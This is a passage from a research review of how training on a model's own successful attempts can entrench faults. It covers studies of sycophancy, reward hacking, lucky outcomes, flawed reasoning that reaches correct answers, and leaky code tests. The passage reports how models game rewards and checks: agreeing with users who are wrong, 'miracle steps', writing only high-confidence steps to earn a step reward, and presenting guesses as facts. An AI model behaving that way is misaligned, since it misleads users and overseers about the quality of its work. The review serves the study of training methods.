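Africa and Mani (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They deliberately trained faults into language models, had each faulty model write new training data, and fine-tuned the model on a selection of that data. They then measured whether the fault had grown.

One of the faults was a spurious correlation. Africa and Mani took restaurant reviews and kept only the positive ones that mention ambiance and the negative ones that don't. A model trained to rate these reviews can learn that the word "ambiance" means a good review. They tested models on 4,279 reviews that break this pattern and measured how often the models followed it anyway. In their main experiments, newly trained models did so 40.3% of the time on average.

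Another fault was sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. The training data consisted of about 20 problems on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In each one, the user suggested a correct answer and the model confirmed it. In the test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and a second model judged whether the first had agreed. The newly trained models agreed 77.6% of the time on average.

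In the version closest to success filtering, each faulty model wrote several answers to every prompt. An outside reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the answers, and Africa and Mani fine-tuned the faulty model on the highest-scoring ones. They ran this five times on each of four models. As a control without selection, they also fine-tuned each model on a single answer per prompt, generated by always choosing the most probable next word.

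| Fault | Runs in which the fault shrank | Average change | p-value | Average change without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 8 of 20 | +1.7 points | 0.503 | +1.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 points | 0.0004 | −0.7 points |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if growth and shrinkage were equally likely. The spurious correlation showed no reliable change, and the averages with and without selection were close. Sycophancy grew by a similar amount on average, but far more consistently.

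With 20 runs, this test can easily miss a real effect. It reaches the usual 5% threshold only if at least 15 runs change in the same direction. If selection truly strengthened the spurious correlation in 70% of runs, the test would detect that only about 42% of the time.

A reward model also differs from a correctness check because it estimates how much people would like an answer, without comparing it to a known solution. Africa and Mani kept the best-scoring answer to every prompt, even if all the candidates were wrong, whereas success filtering would discard every wrong candidate. A correctness check would reject an answer that agrees with a user's mistake, but a reward model may score it highly because it sounds helpful. The growth in sycophancy therefore doesn't show that success filtering would have the same effect.

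Even a perfect correctness check might not have removed the spurious correlation. Africa and Mani used half of the selected reviews to plant it. If the prompts for the next stage came from the other half, as the split suggests, every review that mentioned ambience was still positive. Following the false pattern would then have given the right rating each time, so those answers would have passed the check.

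Their other experiments give more support to the view that the source matters most. One tested reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Fine-tuning a model on its own answers reduced this fault, but picking the best of 16 answers reduced it less than taking a single one, under all three scoring methods. Replacing half the answers with ones from a similar-sized model without the fault doubled the reduction, from 19.5% to 39.0%. Using answers from a much larger model shrank the reduction from 24.9% to 2.4%. These results are noisy, since the two starting figures should have matched when no answers had been replaced. But the gap between the two sources is much larger than that mismatch.

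Sycophancy is the exception. It grew under most forms of selection but not in the control, and Africa and Mani take this as evidence that selection contributed. But the control also differed from most of the selection methods in not drawing its answers at random.

A false link planted in the training data doesn't always lower accuracy. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant features, such as a particular word that appeared in every correct solution, to 10% or 90% of the training examples. Going from 10% to 90% made little difference to accuracy on mathematics problems, and sometimes raised it slightly. Accuracy dropped sharply when the planted pattern made "no answer" the right response to questions about a document. Because the researchers planted these links themselves, their results don't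 show whether filtering creates such links.

### Successful and random attempts by code agents

*A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Han, 2026) compared training on successful attempts with training on a random mixture. The attempts came from a set of 67,074 at software tasks, 48% of which had succeeded. Han fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 500 attempts at a time and measured its loss on 200 others, chosen for their quality. Training on successes alone gave a slightly worse loss (0.4786) than training on the random mixture (0.4737), but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.78). The result was similar with 1,000 attempts.

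Han's evidence for filtering comes from a stricter filter than success alone. Han scored the successful trajectories on features such as how often the agent repeated an action that had just caused an error, then trained on the highest-scoring ones. With 500 trajectories, this beat random selection by only 0.7%, which could be chance. With 2,000, the gap was 3.6%, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016). Filtering may matter more as the dataset grows. But Han did not train on 2,000 unranked successes, so the gain can't be credited to filtering for success alone.

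The gain from selection also depends on which trajectories are used for testing. Han chose the 200 test trajectories with the same quality score that selected the training data. On a random sample of the remaining trajectories, the loss was 0.3943 after training on the 2,000 highest-scoring trajectories and 0.3939 after training on 2,000 random ones. On the lowest-scoring trajectories, random selection did better. Training on the selected data made the model better at predicting similar trajectories, which does not necessarily make it a better agent.

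The finding of no difference between successes and the random mixture is also weak evidence. Han estimates that detecting a 0.7% effect reliably would take about 2,800 test trajectories instead of 200. Loss may also miss the filter's effect, because the average trajectory has about 47,000 tokens and filtering for success may change the probabilities of only a few decisive actions among them. Han used loss because models of this size solve only about 1% of such tasks, too few to compare. When the learner was strong enough to measure solved tasks, the filter sometimes mattered a great deal. In the *daVinci-Agency* experiment, fine-tuning without it halved the average score.

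Africa and Mani measured a planted false link, but they selected attempts with a reward model. Han compared successes with random attempts but measured only loss. None of these studies trained one model on successes and another on random attempts from the same generator, then tested both for a false link.

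## Was the success earned or lucky?

Success filtering keeps attempts that passed because the agent chose well, but also those that passed because of lucky events outside its control. Some researchers argue that the learner then learns to rely on luck it won't have. Russo replies that the learner copies the successful agent's choices but "cannot re-create the luck", and that copying those choices does no harm as long as success is defined as the developer intends. Most of the evidence comes from games, small simulations and driving.

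### Imitating the winners of a gamble

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) describe a game with three actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles. The first gamble gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The second averages −5 and never gives exactly 1. The policy that generates the training data picks each action a third of the time, and the learner imitates the trajectories that ended with a reward of 1.

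Out of 600 attempts, the filter keeps all 200 that took the sure payment and the 100 that won the milder gamble. A learner that copies these exactly gambles a third of the time and averages

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

It could have had 1 every time. More data wouldn't help, because −0.17 is the exact result of the filter, not a sampling error. Paster and colleagues point out that the gamble never loses in the kept trajectories, and that no policy could produce such a set in the real game. They conclude that treating these trajectories as the work of an expert makes no sense.

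The learner is still far better than the generator, which averages about −2.2. Its chance of getting a reward of 1 also rises from 50% to 83%, in line with Russo's theorem. If the developer could collect fresh attempts and repeat the process, the odds of taking the sure payment would double each time. After five exact rounds they would be 32 to 1, and the average reward would be 0.89. Paster and colleagues studied learning from a fixed dataset, where a developer can't collect fresh attempts.

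### Which outcomes an agent can reproduce

Their main target was the Decision Transformer, a 2021 method. It trains a network to predict each action from the history so far and the total reward, or return, that the trajectory went on to earn. When the network acts, the developer asks for a high return. Success filtering is a simple case of the same idea, in which the developer only ever asks for a "pass".

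Paster and colleagues assume unlimited data and a learner that imitates exactly and remembers the whole history. They prove that such a policy then achieves a requested outcome every time if and only if selecting trajectories with that outcome leaves the environment's behaviour unchanged. This means that after any given history, each possible response from the environment must be as likely among the selected trajectories as among all of them.

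The gamble fails this test because it wins half the time in the full data but every time in the selected data. A language model that writes plain text passes because no environment responds to what it writes.

No agent can meet the standard of achieving an outcome every time if the task depends on a tool that sometimes fails. Russo's theorem requires only that the learner pass at least as often as the generator did. Both theorems hold for the same filtered data.

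### Selecting for average results

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces the return a trajectory happened to earn with the average return of trajectories that behaved in the same way. It has three stages:

1. One network sorts the trajectories into clusters. The developer trains it so that the cluster label helps a second network predict the agent's actions but doesn't help a third predict what the environment does next. The clusters then reflect how the agent behaved, not how lucky it was.
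2. Another network estimates the average return in each cluster.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the current state and that average.

In the gambling game, each cluster could hold the trajectories for one action, with average returns of 1, −2.5 and −5. A policy asked for an average return of 1 would then always take the sure payment.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with CQL (Conservative Q-Learning), which estimates the value of each action directly. The highest possible average is 1 in all three tasks.

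| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half the training games came from a near-perfect player and half from one that only stacked pieces in that column, relying on the opponent not to block it. The Decision Transformer's score on this task is uncertain. The paper's main table lists 0.8, but its text says the method could not exceed 0.2, and a simpler network trained the same way scored 0.24.

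The sliding-tile game 2048 is the closest test to success filtering, because the reward was 1 for building a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million steps of data than with 5% of them. The data came from a trained player and a random one, and the averages ESPER learned matched the two players' levels. Much of ESPER's advantage may therefore have come from distinguishing the strong player from a weak one that sometimes got lucky.

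ESPER needs a network that can predict the environment reasonably well. Such prediction is feasible for a board game but would be much harder for an agent that searches the live web. Paster and colleagues also warn that training networks against each other is sensitive to its settings.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) offer a second remedy in *Dichotomy of Control*. Their policy acts on a learned summary of the future. Training penalises the summary for containing any information about chance events beyond what the history and the chosen action already give. To choose an action, the method draws many candidate summaries, estimates the average return for each and uses the best. Unlike ESPER, it allows for random rewards and can distinguish behaviours with the same average return. Yang and colleagues also found an error in an early draft of the ESPER theorem, which required the environment's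 response to be independent of the outcome given only the latest state and action. The corrected theorem conditions on the whole history.

One test by Yang and colleagues has two levers. The good lever succeeds 90% of the time, but the generator pulls it in only 10% of attempts. The bad lever succeeds 10% of the time, and the generator pulls it in the other 90%. Out of 1,000 attempts, each lever produces 90 successes, so a learner trained on the successes pulls each lever half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. Yang and colleagues call this highly suboptimal because 90% was possible. But the learner still does better than the generator, which succeeded only 18% of the time, and another round of exact training on successes from the learner's own attempts would raise its success rate to 82%. Yang and colleagues compare success filtering with the best policy the data could support, while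 Russo compares it with the policy that produced the data.

### Setting the threshold for success

A learner can also end up worse than its generator, and Russo traces this to the definition of success. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a developer can count each trajectory as a success with a probability equal to its return, so that a return of 0.3 counts three times in ten. The chance of success then equals the average return, and the guarantee of improvement applies to the developer's real goal. Developers more often set a threshold and keep every trajectory that reaches it, as *daVinci-Agency* did with code changes that scored at least 0.8. The guarantee then covers only the chance of reaching the threshold.

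An example from Yang and colleagues shows how much the threshold can matter. One action always returns 10. Another returns 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, so it averages 1. If the generator chooses between them evenly, exact imitation gives these results:

| Attempts kept | Share taking the sure action | Learner's average return |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 5.5 |
| Each with probability return/100 | 91% | 9.2 |
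| Return of 10 or more | 99% | 9.9 |
| Return of 100 | 0% | 1.0 |

A moderate threshold beats the faithful rule, and an extreme one makes the learner much worse than the generator. Russo proves a formula for the difference. In any one situation, the gain from a threshold divided by the gain from the faithful rule equals

√(action-influence under the threshold / action-influence under the faithful rule) × correlation

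The first factor measures how sharply the threshold separates the actions, compared with the faithful rule. The correlation between the actions' advantages under the two rules shows whether the threshold favours the actions that serve the real goal. In the table, the first factor is about 1.2 for both thresholds, but the correlation is 1 for the threshold of 10 and −1 for the threshold of 100, so the threshold of 100 favours the wrong action.

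Russo illustrates the same pattern with 100 levers. Ninety-nine have volatile rewards that average 0.5 but mostly fall near 0 or 1. The last one averages 0.9 and usually gives a reward close to that. The generator picks levers at random. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter keeps 92% of attempts with the good lever and about 30% of those with a typical volatile one, which triples the good lever's share of the attempts. With a threshold of 0.99, it keeps only 1.5% of attempts with the good lever and about 6% of those with a typical volatile one, so filtering moves the learner away from the best lever.

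*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that when outcomes depend partly on chance, conditioning on a high return favours actions whose best results are high, rather than those with a high average. This problem doesn't arise when attempts are scored only as pass (1) or fail (0), because an action's average score is then its pass rate. So if the developer cares only about passing, chance in the environment can't make exact success filtering favour the wrong action.

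Passing a check is often not a reliable sign of a good method, because a weak checker may pass wrong work and some failures do more harm than others. Suppose an agent can repair a database with a command that works 70% of the time and otherwise deletes everything, or with a slower method that works 60% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. If the generator uses each half the time, the risky command makes up 54% of the kept attempts. The filter has correctly favoured the method that passes more often, but the database's owner would prefer the slower one. Removing the failures also removed the evidence of how bad they were, just as the filter in the gambling game removed every loss of 6.

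### Choosing an action and predicting its result

Luck can still mislead a model about how the world works, even when it doesn't distort the choice of actions. In an invented example, a coding agent is told that a bug is in one of four files. In half its attempts, it picks a file at random and edits it without reading it, and it passes only if it picked the right one, which happens 25% of the time. In the other half, it opens the files first, and 60% of those attempts pass.

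Out of 1,000 attempts, half of them guesses and half careful, 125 guesses and 300 careful attempts pass. Every guess in the kept data is right, though three quarters of all guesses were wrong. But keeping only the passing attempts raises the careful share from 50% to 71% (300 of 425). A learner that copies these frequencies guesses less often than the generator did, so it passes about 50% of the time instead of 42.5%, though its guesses are still right only a quarter of the time.

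The kept attempts contain a false link between the file the agent picked and the file that held the bug. The two were unrelated across all the guesses, but they always match among the kept ones because both affect whether an attempt passes, which makes passing a collider. Whether the model learns this link depends on which parts of the trajectory it trains on.

If training includes the replies from tools, it teaches the model that tests always pass after an edit, whether or not the model read the file first, because the filter kept only attempts that passed. An agent that used these predictions to plan would have no reason to open the files. The advantage of opening them shows up in how often each action appears in the kept data, but not in the test results that follow.

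Developers of agents usually leave tool replies out of the training loss. The model still reads them, but doesn't learn to produce them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, tells developers to train on the model's own thoughts, tool calls and answers, and to mask everything that came from outside. *ReToolSQL* (2026) masks the rows that a database returns so that the model doesn't memorise them, and *AgentMath* (2025) does the same with the output of a code interpreter. The usual reasons for masking, like these, have nothing to do with luck, but masking also blocks the most direct way for a model to learn that its gambles always succeed.

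The agent is still trained on its own sentences. Suppose it writes "the bug is in the second file" before each blind edit. That sentence was true in a quarter of the original guesses and is true in all the kept ones. If the agent imitated the kept text exactly, it wouldn't write the sentence more often than it guesses. But it may learn from such text that its unchecked statements are reliable, and then report guesses as facts or stop verifying them. This is a prediction from the causal argument, not an experimental result.

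Training on tool replies can also help. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 trajectories of command-line work. They trained one version of each model on actions alone and another on actions and replies. The two versions did about equally well at first. After the same reinforcement learning, the smaller model trained on replies solved 7.2% of a set of hard tasks at the first attempt, compared with 5.6% for the version trained on actions alone. The larger model trained on replies did slightly worse than its counterpart at the first attempt (11.0% against 12.3%), but solved more tasks when allowed 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). Training on actions alone also made models worse at predicting the terminal's replies than they had been before fine-tuning.

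Zhang and colleagues changed only which words counted in the loss and didn't compare filtered trajectories with unfiltered ones. A developer who applied their method only to successful attempts would train the model on replies selected for good luck.

Some models only predict replies, and their developers have good reason to keep failed attempts in the training data. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict what a machine-learning program will print, so that an agent can compare several programs without running them all. They explain that they kept failed runs because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where the agent most needs it. In their test set, 1,094 of the 1,700 programs crashed. The model correctly predicted the printed output for 76% of those crashes and 87% of the clean runs.

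### Evidence from driving

Driving shows both problems, since a driver has to choose an action and predict what other people will do. In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) simulated a car that follows another along a straight road. Half the time the car in front brakes hard at the last moment, and half the time it speeds away, but the follower can't tell in advance which. The follower earns reward for distance and gets a penalty of 100 for crashing. The training data came from controllers that ranged from cautious to reckless.

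| Method | Average return | Trips without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all the data | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the best controller's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |
| Separate models of driver and traffic | 78.5 | 100% |

When the Decision Transformer was asked for the highest return in the data, it crashed every time the front car braked. A following car can earn that return only by driving fast behind a car that speeds away, so asking for it amounted to setting an extreme threshold. When asked for a more modest return, the model avoided every crash and did better than plain imitation, as one would expect from Russo's analysis.

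The Trajectory Transformer failed differently. It predicts the driver's actions and the traffic together, then searches for the sequence with the highest predicted return. When the search was aggressive, it sometimes chose a future in which both cars continued at full speed, as if the driver could choose what the front car did. Villaflor and colleagues avoided this by training one model of the driver and another of the traffic, then picking the plan whose worst predicted outcome was best.

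Villaflor and colleagues had mixed results in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. On one benchmark, the Decision Transformer completed 92.0% of its trips when given the highest return as its target, while plain imitation completed 95.3%. They suspect optimism caused the shortfall, but the transformer's results varied so much between training runs that the gap could be due to chance. On a harder benchmark, the transformer outscored plain imitation, 63.4 to 51.7.

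*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that selected data can distort predictions. A driving world model takes a camera image and a planned path and generates a video of what would happen next. The usual training videos contain almost no collisions, because crashes are rare and the drivers who record the footage nearly always avoid them. Almost every dangerous moment in the data therefore ends safely, which is similar to the effect of a success filter, although nobody deleted the crashes.

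The researchers took 100 recordings of real accidents and gave each model the view half a second before impact and the car's actual path. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes, while the researchers' own model did so in 86%. In many of the other videos from Vista and GEM, the car left the path it had been given, often by slowing or stopping. In others, the vehicle ahead kept pace so the gap never closed, or the other vehicle vanished.

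The new model had trained on roughly equal amounts of routine city driving and footage from a collection of accident videos. About 78% of the clips from that collection showed crashes, and the rest showed normal driving. The model rarely predicted collisions that didn't happen. It did so 8% of the time on uneventful clips from the accident collection, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM, and no more than 1% of the time on ordinary city driving. So it hadn't simply learned that footage like the accident collection's ends in a crash.

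The accident videos may not explain the whole gap. The new model's training also gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users. In addition, the 100 test scenes came from the same collection as the model's accident videos, though from recordings held back from training. Comparing the model with a version trained only on routine driving, but otherwise the same, would have isolated the effect of the data.

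The researchers also tested whether better predictions led to better decisions. They drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart and used each model's predictions to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model's predictions favoured braking at all 30 moments tested, and Vista's at nine of them. Before the dummy moved, when driving on was correct, Vista's predictions led to the right choice every time. The new model's did so 90% of the time, and its three errors were all braking slightly too early.

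## Right answers from wrong reasoning

A poor attempt can pass by luck or because the checker checks only the final answer. A model that guesses on a true/false question is right half the time, and when it is right, success filtering keeps whatever reasoning it wrote before the guess.

### Lucky guesses

One limitation of STaR, according to Zelikman and colleagues, is that it collects many poor rationales when guessing often gives the right answer, as with yes-or-no decisions. They call filtering these out an open problem.

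An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20% of the questions and guesses the rest at random:

| Form of the answer | Questions answered correctly | Guesses among the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 60% | 67% |
| Five options | 36% | 44% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 20.1% | 0.4% |

Guesses make up 80% of all attempts, so the filter reduces their share in every row. But on true/false questions, two thirds of the kept rationales still come from guesses.

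CommonsenseQA, where STaR did well, has five options per question. Simple tricks such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question get about 30% right without any reasoning. Some rationales that led to correct answers were circular: the answer must have the property in the question, the chosen option has it, so that option is correct.

STaR seems to have improved the reasoning anyway. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and these raters were 30% more likely to prefer the later rationale. But when the researchers made the model's sampling more random to collect more data, it reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse. In arithmetic, the model's written working became meaningless and it stopped improving.

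Repeated filtering gradually removes guesses, because they pass less often than sound reasoning. It does not remove a bad method that passes every time, such as recalling a memorized answer or writing a faulty program that the tests always accept.

### Flawed reasoning during training

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions to mathematics problems step by step. Every model produced false positives, meaning solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning, and harder problems led to more of them. General-purpose models produced more than mathematics models did, and even a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a general-purpose one with 70 billion. Sampling more answers and picking the best raised accuracy but didn't close the gap between correct answers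 and sound solutions. The researchers argue that models trained on false positives mainly learn the answers, but they didn't train any models to test this.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked correct answers with flawed reasoning through training. They first had a judge model, Qwen3-32B, read correct solutions by three other models, and it found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of them. The rate depends heavily on the task and on how strict the judge is. In the puzzle study by Nguyen and Trinh, an AI agent rejected just over 1% of the correct trajectories.

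Ding and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, rewarding it for correct answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its correct solutions had flawed reasoning throughout training. GRPO gives correct solutions the same reward whether their reasoning is sound or flawed. Keeping only successful attempts would also leave the ratio of sound to flawed solutions unchanged, because both kinds would pass the filter.

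Flawed solutions that still reached the right answer were most common on problems that a model rarely solved. In a trial run, Ding and colleagues gave these solutions the same reward as wrong answers, −1. The model improved more slowly at first but later scored clearly higher on AIME 2024, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They conclude that rewarding flawed solutions helps the model early in training, when it can seldom produce a sound one, but holds it back later.

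Their remedy, also called FAPO, gives a sound solution a reward of 1, one that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning 0, and a wrong one −1. GRPO compares each reward with the average for the same problem, so training makes these flawed solutions more likely until sound attempts outnumber wrong ones, and less likely after that. For example, if one of eight attempts early in training is sound, two are flawed and five are wrong, the average is −0.5, and a reward of 0 is above it. If five are sound later in training, two are flawed and one is wrong, the average is 0.5, and a reward of 0 is below it.

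To detect the flaws cheaply, Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the first wrong step. They compared FAPO with ordinary GRPO on a model with 32 billion parameters:

| Test | Score, GRPO | Score, FAPO | Flawed share of correct answers, GRPO | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 42.4 | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5 | 33.5 | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 51.0 | 53.1 | 45.7% | 42.0% |

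The multiple-choice test had by far the largest share of flawed solutions, as the guessing calculation predicts, and FAPO reduced flaws least on that test. Qwen3-32B judged which solutions were flawed, but it had also labelled the examples used to train the flaw detector, so it and the detector may miss the same flaws. People who read correct solutions also found fewer flaws with FAPO, but they read only 20 per model on each test.

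Flawed solutions may stop being useful quite early in training. Ding and colleagues tried starting the penalty at three different points with the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 32.1 without a penalty. It scored 34.6 when the penalty started once sound attempts were twice as common as wrong ones, 36.8 when they were equally common, and 39.6 at the earliest point, when sound attempts were half as common.

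FAPO relies on a penalty that success filtering lacks, so filtering on the answer alone would reinforce flawed solutions in every round. A developer could get an effect similar to FAPO's by keeping flawed solutions in early rounds and discarding them later, though Ding and colleagues didn't test that.

### Miracle steps and rubrics

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified the flaws. They used PPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward based only on the final answer, and four annotators then examined its correct solutions.

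| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests a rule on three numbers and declares it true for all | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the right answer after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
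| Irrelevant error | Gets −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these are gaps in rigour that would rarely matter outside a proof. Miracle steps are more worrying because the answer seems to come from somewhere other than the reasoning. Mang and colleagues looked for the source by making the model answer without any working and collecting its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33–73% of problems, depending on the test. On AIME, 64 different random guesses would include the right answer only about 6% of the time.

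The right answer was among the 64 answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised answers during pretraining, though they stress that the evidence is only a correlation. If they are right, filtering on the final answer can't remove these solutions, because a correctly remembered answer always passes. Imitating these solutions also wouldn't help a model solve a problem whose answer it has never seen.

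Stronger models from 2025 also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which all the small model's correct answers had come from flawed reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. These rates are probably higher than usual because the questions were selected for this kind of error.

To fix this, Mang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning as well as the answer, as Setlur and colleagues did with per-step DPO. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, listing what a sound solution must establish, whichever valid method it uses. They then trained a small model to score solutions against the rubric from 0 to 10 and used that score as the reward in a new PPO run.

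Mang and colleagues then sampled 1,024 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem. The model trained with rubrics found at least one sound solution to 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the model trained on final answers. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer solutions with more room for small slips.

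Gemini also scored the examples that trained the small scoring model and judged whether the final solutions were sound. In a human check, its judgments were fairly accurate and didn't favour the rubric-trained model. But part of the gain may come from Gemini's ability rather than the rubrics, and Mang and colleagues didn't separate the two effects.

Rewards for reasoning can also go wrong. About 18% of the solutions that got full marks from the small scoring model were false positives. In a separate experiment, Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the proportion of steps it got right before its first error. The model learned to write only high-confidence steps, which produced more unexplained jumps.

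A developer could add a rubric to success filtering and keep only correct solutions that score above a threshold. This would remove many miracle steps from the training data, but the PPO results don't show how much imitating the remaining solutions would help.

### More attempts at hard problems

When a model keeps failing at a problem, a developer may sample more attempts until one passes. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that this raises the share of false positives in the training data.

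Let α be the chance that an attempt is truly correct and ε the chance that the checker passes a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the share of passing attempts that are false positives is

(1 − α) × ε / (α + (1 − α) × ε)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so more sampling doesn't change the share for any one problem. But it does add problems to the data that the model almost never solves, and a pass on one of these is more likely to be false. Rao and colleagues prove that if a problem's only pass comes on the last of N attempts, the expected chance that the pass is false rises with N. The proof assumes that ε is the same for every problem.

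In an invented example, the checker passes 2% of wrong attempts:

| Chance of a correct attempt | False positives among passes | At least one pass in 4 attempts | At least one pass in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 28% | 25% | 68% |
| 1% | 66% | 11% | 38% |

With equal numbers of the three kinds of problem and one passing attempt kept per problem, false positives make up about 12% of the data after 4 attempts per problem and 22% after 16. If the developer keeps every passing attempt, false positives make up 8% on average in both cases, because the easy problems also contribute more passing attempts as the number of attempts grows. The share of false positives therefore rises only if the developer limits how many attempts to keep per problem, which developers often do to stop easy problems from dominating the data.

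Rao and colleagues had people check answers that an automatic checker had passed. The share of false positives was 28% when the model needed two attempts to pass, 35% when it needed three to four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Two AI judges found about half as many false positives or fewer.

The effect on the trained model was much less clear. Rao and colleagues used DPO on pairs of passing and failing attempts, rather than training the model to imitate only passing ones. When they fixed the training set at 5,000 pairs, accuracy was between 21.3% and 21.4% whether they sampled 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts per problem.

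Rao and colleagues also replaced the correct answer with "0" for 20% of the problems. With 16 attempts, the model produced a false positive, a solution matching the false answer, 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% for two attempts. But after four rounds of training, the 16-attempt model scored higher, at 19.1% compared with 12.7%. The researchers attribute the two-attempt model's lower score to a shortage of training data.

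The probability argument is about how a developer selects the data, so it applies equally to success filtering with a limit per problem. The accuracy results depend on DPO and may not hold there.

### Software tests that accept wrong programs

A weak set of software tests accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that consistent errors like this may do more harm than random ones. In one experiment Zhang cites, Plesner and colleagues flipped the checker's verdicts at random, and reinforcement learning worked nearly as well with up to 15% of them flipped. In another, Egashira and colleagues rewarded systematic errors in arithmetic, and the damage ranged from stalled progress to collapse.

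Both of those experiments added the errors artificially. Zhang instead studied the errors already present in MBPP, the set of short Python tasks, which has about three tests per task. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 per task. A false positive is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones. Zhang trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with the original "leaky" tests as the reward and another with only the extra tests. The two runs were otherwise identical, with 250 training tasks, 400 steps of GRPO and eight attempts per task at each step. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds and with two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families.

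Zhang preregistered the study's main questions and thresholds before collecting the data for them. The preregistered results are therefore stronger evidence than the exploratory ones, which came from analyzing data Zhang already had.

The main preregistered question was whether training on leaky tests made the model worse on new tasks. On 292 held-out tasks, scored with the extra tests, the Qwen model trained on the leaky tests was 0.20 percentage points behind. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind, well inside the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set. This rules out a large loss, but training had raised scores by only about two points, so a loss of 0.7 points would be roughly a third of that gain.

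Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from each untrained model and measured how often a program that passed the original tests failed the extra tests. This audit predicted where false positives would appear during training. On tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of the programs that earned a reward from the leaky tests were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

| Measure | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama | Status |
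|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the audit and false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | Preregistered |
| Extra false positives on flagged tasks (percentage points) | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 | Preregistered |
| False positives with genuinely wrong code | 48% | 45% | 63% | Exploratory |
| Groups with a pass in which every pass was false | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% | Exploratory |

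A program can fail the extra tests without being wrong, because some of those tests reject correct code or use invalid inputs. Zhang checked all 2,821 of the Qwen model's false positives against written rules and confirmed real bugs in about half. The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because many of the programs came from the same few tasks.

The last row of the table counts groups of eight attempts at the same task. In 12–14% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive. In those groups, GRPO makes only false positives more likely on that task. When a group has both correct programs and false positives, GRPO rewards them equally.

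Zhang found no sign that this taught the models to exploit the weak tests. False positives made up about 15% of the Qwen model's rewarded programs both near the start and near the end of training. A search found no programs designed to trick the tests. On the task that produced the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model wasn't repeating one exploit.

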